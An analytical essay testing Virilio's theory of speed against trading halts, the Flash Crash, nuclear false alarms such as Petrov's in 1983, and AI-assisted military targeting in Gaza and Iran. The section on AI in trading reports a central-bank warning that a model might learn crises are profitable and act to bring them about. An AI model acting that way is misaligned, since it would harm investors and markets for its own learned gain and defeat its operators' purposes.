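A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading after a price has moved by a set amount. It is close to the legal protection for "distances of time" that Virilio had imagined in *Open Sky*. American exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the 1987 crash, but in 2010 the first threshold was a fall of 10 per cent in the Dow, and the Flash Crash stopped just short of it. Regulators then lowered the thresholds and added limits for single shares. The main rules for American shares are now these:

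| Price movement | Consequence |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close | All share trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3.25 p.m. or later |
| S&P 500 falls 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes, with the same exception |
| S&P 500 falls 20% | Trading ends for the day |
| A large company's share reaches a limit 5% from its average over the last five minutes, and stays there for 15 seconds | Trading in that share stops for at least 5 minutes |
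| Most other shares priced above $3 do the same at 10% | Trading in that share stops for at least 5 minutes |

The S&P 500 was down more than 8 per cent at its lowest on 6 May 2010, so today's first threshold would have triggered a 15-minute halt across the whole share market. In that time people can read the news, telephone a client and check whether their data are sound, which they could not do in the CME's five-second pause. The market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. On some of those days prices kept falling after trading resumed, as they should if people reconsider and still want to sell.

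Halts can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading in individual securities nearly 1,300 times. Many of these securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Their prices "appeared to come unhinged from their underlying value", according to a source quoted by Encyclopedia.pub. A trader cannot easily price a fund while some of the shares it holds are not trading, so pausing one security can leave traders in other securities with less information.

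In January 2016 China's stock exchanges introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5 per cent and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7 per cent. The rule ended trading early on two of its first four days, the second time after less than half an hour, and the regulator suspended it. The halt was meant to give investors time, but the two thresholds were so close together that once trading resumed, investors had reason to sell quickly before the market shut.

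### Distance at machine speed

O'Brien's prediction holds for someone who trades by the hour, who can work equally well from London or Tokyo, but it fails for high-frequency traders. The New York Stock Exchange matches orders in a data centre at Mahwah, New Jersey, about 800 miles from Chicago. In 2011 the fastest fibre route between them that MacKenzie knew of took about 16 milliseconds, and light in a vacuum would need just over four. If a program in Chicago and one in Mahwah detect the same bargain at the same moment, the order from Mahwah will always arrive first.

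Firms therefore pay to place their own computers in the exchange's building, a practice called colocation. A single rack could cost $10,000 a month. Even a rack's position inside the building mattered, and the exchange took care to give every spot equally fast access. Other firms have since built chains of microwave towers between Chicago and New Jersey, because radio waves travel faster through air than light does through glass. Faster communication has made a few metres matter to these traders, who would not have cared about a few miles a generation earlier.

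Brad Katsuyama, a trader who had watched prices move away from him as he tried to buy, founded the Investors Exchange (IEX) with colleagues to resist faster traders' tactics. IEX sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. This gives the exchange's computers time to update their prices before a faster trader can exploit the old ones. The delay can make trading fairer, but it is too short for anyone to notice, let alone to make a more thoughtful decision.

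### Speed without wealth

*Accidentology*, an article that tests Virilio's theory on the Flash Crash, treats the crash as an early sign of the integral accident. It credits him with drawing attention to accidents that threaten closely connected societies. But it objects that he prefers suggestion to evidence, and that he studies the political economy of speed without a political economy of wealth. It argues that this results in a grand theory of general conditions "that do not exist", which overlooks how regularly the economic system itself produces crises.

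The criticism of Virilio's evidence is fair, as his remark on the Asian crisis shows. The Flash Crash spread from Chicago to New York within minutes because programs linked the two markets, much as Virilio expected. But it fell well short of an accident that strikes everywhere, since it stayed mostly within American markets and the losses were modest.

Virilio had an answer to the charge about wealth. He told *Le Monde* in 2008, in the translation that Armitage passed on, that "this economy of wealth has become an economy of speed", and that criticizing profits alone was reductionist. Colocation supports part of this, because a firm can make money simply by being a few microseconds ahead. But the firm has to buy that lead, and buys it to make a profit, so wealth still explains who is fast and why they want to be.

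Explaining the crash by speed also leaves out the old bargain between exchanges and their dealers. MacKenzie describes how the New York Stock Exchange's official market makers, the "specialists", could see orders that others could not, and in return had to keep trading going with their own money when sellers outnumbered buyers. Electronic trading removed most of this privilege and duty, and by 2010 a one-cent stub quote was enough to meet the remaining obligation. Investors gained on ordinary days because the gap between buying and selling prices, sometimes 25 cents a share under human dealers, was often down to one cent. But on the worst days they no longer had a buyer who was obliged to stay. Regulators could have kept that obligation at any speed of trading.

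Speed explains the 2008 crisis even less well. Lenders built up subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit records, over several years. American house prices peaked in 2006, and the losses spread through banks for more than a year before Lehman failed. Virilio himself traces the crisis to housing credit that borrowers could not sustain, and he counts the people who lost their homes as its victims. His emphasis on speed suits the final stage, when lenders refused credit to banks within days. But before that, bankers and regulators had years to think about the loans, and many had good financial reasons to avoid doing so. The French site Rhuthmos adds that two years later, the great final crash Virilio expected had not come.

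### Artificial intelligence in trading

The trading programs of 2010 followed rules simple enough to write on a page. Regulators have since begun to worry about systems that learn their own strategies. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* that firms using similar models might take similar positions and sell together under stress. It also said a model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely, even if no one intended it. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticized the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for waiting to see what happened, and urged the Bank and the FCA to run stress tests for AI-driven market shocks.

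The Bank's first warning is more about the similarity of firms' models than about speed, and a trading halt is less effective against that problem. The five-second pause in 2010 worked because buyers who disagreed with the falling price came forward. If most firms rely on models that interpret a crisis in the same way, even a longer pause may only bring in more sell orders.

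## Nuclear warning and military decisions made with AI

An exchange can halt trading because it controls its own market, but nobody can halt a missile in flight. Eighteen years before *Open Sky*, Virilio argued in his writing about missiles that speed would take decisions away from people.

### Warning times in 1977

In "The State of Emergency", the closing chapter of *Speed and Politics*, Virilio describes how nuclear warning times shrank. In 1962, he writes, the two superpowers had fifteen minutes' warning of an attack, and Soviet missiles in Cuba threatened to cut the American warning to thirty seconds. By 1972 the normal warning was ten minutes for ballistic missiles and two for satellite weapons. He expected it to fall below "one fatal minute", when a head of state would lose the power of "reflection and decision" and "several strategic computer programs" would decide whether to go to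 war. *Open Sky* only hints that losing the time to respond would leave such decisions to machines.

Virilio gives no sources for these figures, and warning times have not kept shrinking as he expected. A land-based missile still takes about thirty minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, as it did in the 1960s, because gravity and the length of the path largely fix the time. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast arrives much sooner. For a government that wants to fire back before the missiles land, the decision window is roughly

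w = f − d − c − r

where *f* is the flight time, *d* the time until sensors detect the launch, *c* the time to check the warning and pass it on, and *r* the time to send an order and carry it out. Faster missiles reduce *f* and narrow the window. Faster sensors, computers and communications reduce *d*, *c* and *r*, and so widen it. Virilio's forecast takes account only of the narrowing.

In one of Virilio's own examples, faster communication widened the margin for decision. During the Cuban crisis, Washington needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's long messages, and the two governments then set up the "hot line" between them. In June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, the United States sent aircraft towards it and used the hot line to tell Moscow why. The call reassured the Soviet leaders, who were watching the planes on radar, and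 gave them a reason to wait. Virilio nevertheless takes from this episode the image of a president as a "test pilot" with a very narrow margin, and predicts that linked computers will replace the telephone call.

The chapter's remarks on automation have lasted better. Virilio quotes Andrew Stratton's observation that automation moves human error from the moment of action to the moment of design, rather than abolishing it. Nobody may be able to correct the mistake when the system acts.

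Virilio returned to the subject in the CTheory interview, after NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo. He and Armitage discuss how far the automation of warfare had come since the 1991 Gulf War, and Virilio concludes that "a piece of software", and no longer a Caesar or a Napoleon, decides the fate of a war. His evidence is FalconView, which he attributes to Microsoft and credits with enabling the destruction of bridges. But FalconView came from the Georgia Tech Research Institute, and was a mapping program that aircrews used to plan missions. Allied governments argued over targets throughout the campaign, so software had hardly replaced political decisions.

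The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, in the same war, is a better example. Virilio mentions it only in connection with satellite guidance. The bombs hit the point the planners had chosen, but the planners had misidentified the building, and the databases meant to catch such a mistake did not show that the embassy had moved there. Stratton described this kind of error, and the planners had had days to find it.

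Noonan (2019), in *Paul Virilio and the temporal conditions of philosophical thinking*, extends the argument to the whole of society. Noonan writes that, if Virilio is right, technology is on course to displace human decisions from politics, the economy, war, culture and science, because human thought is too slow. His examples are programs that trade a stock or fire a missile under preset conditions. He defends slow philosophical thinking as necessary because the routines that machines speed up are damaging the conditions of life. His conclusion about displacement depends on Virilio being right, however. A program replaces a slow decision-maker only where someone has decided that a fast answer is worth more than a considered one, and that judgement differs between a stock order and a court case.

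### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

The Soviet Union built its early-warning satellites to gain time. Ground radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, which left leaders perhaps 15 minutes to decide. Forden, Podvig and Postol explain in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001) that satellites able to detect the launch itself might extend this to 30 minutes.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, this new system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. The likely cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite Cosmos 1382 and the missile field at Malmstrom in Montana lined up so that the glare reached the satellite's infrared sensors, which registered it as rocket exhaust.

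Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in the bunker south of Moscow that received the alarm. In BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, an interview thirty years later, he recalls that no rule set how long he could think before reporting a strike, though everyone knew that each second he used was a second less for the leadership. The computer rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". He had several reasons to doubt it:

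- Operators who were also watching for missiles told him that they had seen none.
- The alert had passed 28 or 29 security checks, and he found it suspicious that it had done so that easily.
- He expected an American attack to be massive, and thought that nobody would start a war with five missiles.
- He knew that the system, which had only just entered service, had flaws.

Petrov decided in less than five minutes and told army headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. He had no time to discover the cause, and he later put the odds that he was right at 50-50. He was sure only after 23 minutes had passed without an explosion. The first few minutes let him compare the alarm with what he already knew, and the rest allowed time for more evidence, because ground radars would have detected real warheads before they landed.

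The evidence does not support the popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. At least three more command centres stood between his bunker and a decision, and Forden and colleagues think the alert may have gone to the General Staff automatically. Soviet forces were still organized mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate, so a satellite alarm alone would probably have led at most to a preliminary order to ready the forces, and the leadership would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before firing.

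The incident shows that a few minutes can be enough for a well-informed person to reject a machine's conclusion, but not how often people would do so. Petrov believed his colleagues, career soldiers trained to obey orders, would have passed the alarm on. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* also had a few minutes to assess an aircraft, and shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The ship's computer correctly showed the plane climbing, but under stress the crew believed it was descending to attack.

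During the June 1980 false alarms in the United States, a faulty chip filled warning displays with missiles, and officers checked the displays against the satellites and radars, which showed nothing. AI could remove this ability to check a warning. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, points out that people do not normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, and so cannot be certain that its assessment is correct. Petrov could suspect the 29 checks only because he knew what they were, whereas an officer who receives only a confidence score has less to reason with, however much time is left.

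### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call published an investigation into how the Israeli army chose bombing targets in Gaza. The investigation, Abraham's *‘Lavender’*, draws on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. They described a program, Lavender, that learned the characteristics of known militants from surveillance data and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people.

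These officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right in 90 per cent of cases. The army then let officers treat Lavender's output as an order. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and that he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

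The army rejected this account. It said that such tools only assist officers, that an analyst must independently verify every target, and that the army assesses the expected civilian harm of each strike individually. It also called Lavender "simply a database", according to The Conversation. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) presents both accounts, including the defence that AI output is only a preliminary step. Both could be partly true, since a written rule can require a full review that officers under pressure reduce to seconds. Later reporting supports the claim that the army used the program widely, but does not confirm the figure of 20 seconds. An author in the London Review of Books writes that separate sources confirmed the wide use of Lavender and two related tools over two years of war.

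American forces used AI on a similar scale in the 2026 war with Iran. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Palantir's Maven Smart System helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. The system combines satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals. According to press reports summarized by The Decoder, it contained Anthropic's model Claude, and it suggested and ranked targets, supplied their coordinates and recommended weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that by 8 April the White House had counted over 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

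A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but officers may have had longer to consider each target, because many can work in parallel and planners can prepare lists months ahead. The public figures do not include the review time per target, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss Maven's performance, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

One of the first day's strikes hit a school in Minab. Al-Monitor, citing media reports, says the building once belonged to a military complex. If old records led to the strike, it repeats the Belgrade error, and a faster system would only have made the same mistake sooner. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate,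 critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a hearing in Washington that September warned that AI might propose targets faster than people can authenticate them. Neither account establishes what part AI played at Minab.

There is little longer-term evidence. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examines early American use of AI targeting in Somalia. Civilian harm rose after the United States introduced the technology, and Shabibi finds no evidence that the technology reduced harm. This counts against the promise of greater precision, but it does not prove that AI caused the rise, because the United States had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began.

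### Speed, volume and trust

Virilio attributes lost reflection to speed. In targeting, at least two other causes can have the same result, and they call for different remedies.

Physical speed explains the haste when an incoming weapon sets the deadline, as in 1983. It explains little about Lavender, because the people Lavender marked were mostly at home. One of Abraham's sources described a case in which the army located a man in a house at 8 p.m. and bombed the house at 3 a.m. By then he had left with his family, but two other families with children were in the building. The army had seven hours to check his location again but did not.

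The volume of recommendations can reduce review time even when no single case is urgent. If *R* reviewers each work *H* hours and the system proposes *N* targets, the average time for each target is at most

t = RH / N

One person spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours. Spending 20 minutes on each would take about 12,300 hours, or about a month for fifty analysts working eight-hour days, and an army at war could find that many analysts. Time was short because the army chose to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target, where earlier lists had held a few dozen senior figures, and because superiors kept demanding more targets. One officer said that on days without enough targets, they lowered the score required for an attack.

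People who trust a machine can stop checking its output even when they have time. The Israeli military used a sample showing that Lavender was 90 per cent accurate as the reason to drop further checks. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants, and accuracy probably fell when officers lowered the threshold. Checking that a target is male does not reveal whether the program has wrongly marked him. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes the hurried reviews to a likely mix of automation bias (the habit of accepting a machine's answer), pressure for quantity and fatigue.

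Experiments can isolate trust in AI better than wartime testimony can. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues asked volunteers to control a simulated armed drone. The volunteers saw a rapid series of pictures marked as friend or enemy, then classified one of them from memory and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, the volunteers usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. But the pictures went by so fast that the volunteers had good reason to doubt their memory, and the study does not show whether a longer review would have helped.

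In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested time limits on people solving logic puzzles with AI help. Time pressure changed which kinds of help were useful, and people who tended to over-rely on the AI used that help differently from others. Extra time is therefore unlikely to affect every reviewer in the same way. A military version of the test would have to vary the time per target and the number of targets separately, and include known errors for reviewers to catch.

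### When a fast machine helps

The equation for review time also supports the case for automation. If a program finds in a minute what once took an analyst a day to find, a commander who keeps *N* the same can use the rest of the day to review the doubtful cases. RUSI accepts that machine learning could in theory give analysts a more rigorous picture of a target. Whether it does depends on how the commander uses the saved time, and in both wars the armies used at least some of it to strike more targets.

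The case for fast machines is stronger in missile defence, where the alternative may be no defence at all. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where a rocket will land and helps its crew ignore those heading for open ground. Residents of Sderot, next to Gaza, have about 15 seconds to reach shelter. No committee could deliberate in that time, and doing so would add little, since the people who wrote the rules had months to consider them. Firing an interceptor at a false alarm over empty ground also does far less harm than firing a nuclear missile in response to one.

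In March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait mistook a British Tornado jet for an anti-radar missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide, and that the system would probably have reclassified the plane if they had waited, because its path was changing. This is good evidence for Virilio's view of delay, but also evidence that better design was needed, because the inquiry faulted the criteria for classifying missiles and found that the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed.

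Defenders of computer networks have more opportunity to prepare. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks by people using AI agents. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). A company can install updates and restrict access before an attack begins, without having to outpace the attacker. Faster attackers leave less time to install an update, but usually still enough for a person to do it.

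### Human control and the time to use it

Governments have mostly responded with promises to keep people in charge. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement rules out what Virilio feared in 1977, handing the launch decision to a program, but it still allows for a president who has only five minutes to respond to an alarm.

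In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations on autonomous weapons, alongside governments' expert talks in Geneva. Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a binding treaty by 2026. Most proposals concern how much human judgement or control an attack requires. The International Committee of the Red Cross came closer to protecting the time people have to make decisions in 2021, when it recommended limits on how long and how widely such weapons operate, and supervision that allows "timely intervention". Lavender would probably fall outside a ban on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, because an officer approved each strike.

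After Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Even if it were written down, "involved" would be a weak standard, since the officer who spent 20 seconds on each target was involved.

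A rule that protected time to decide would have to limit something measurable. For targeting, it could cap the number of recommendations per reviewer, or require reviewers to check the evidence again if hours have passed since the last check. For nuclear weapons, the most effective measure is the ability to survive an attack and retaliate later, because a government that does not need to launch on warning can wait to see whether the warning is true.

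Virilio argued in *Speed and Politics* that a treaty must limit speed if it is to limit strategic arms. Ten years later, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty limited speed indirectly by banning American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. These included the Pershing II, which could reach Soviet territory from West Germany in about ten minutes. Both governments had destroyed these missiles by 1991, which removed one of the shortest warning times in Europe. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.
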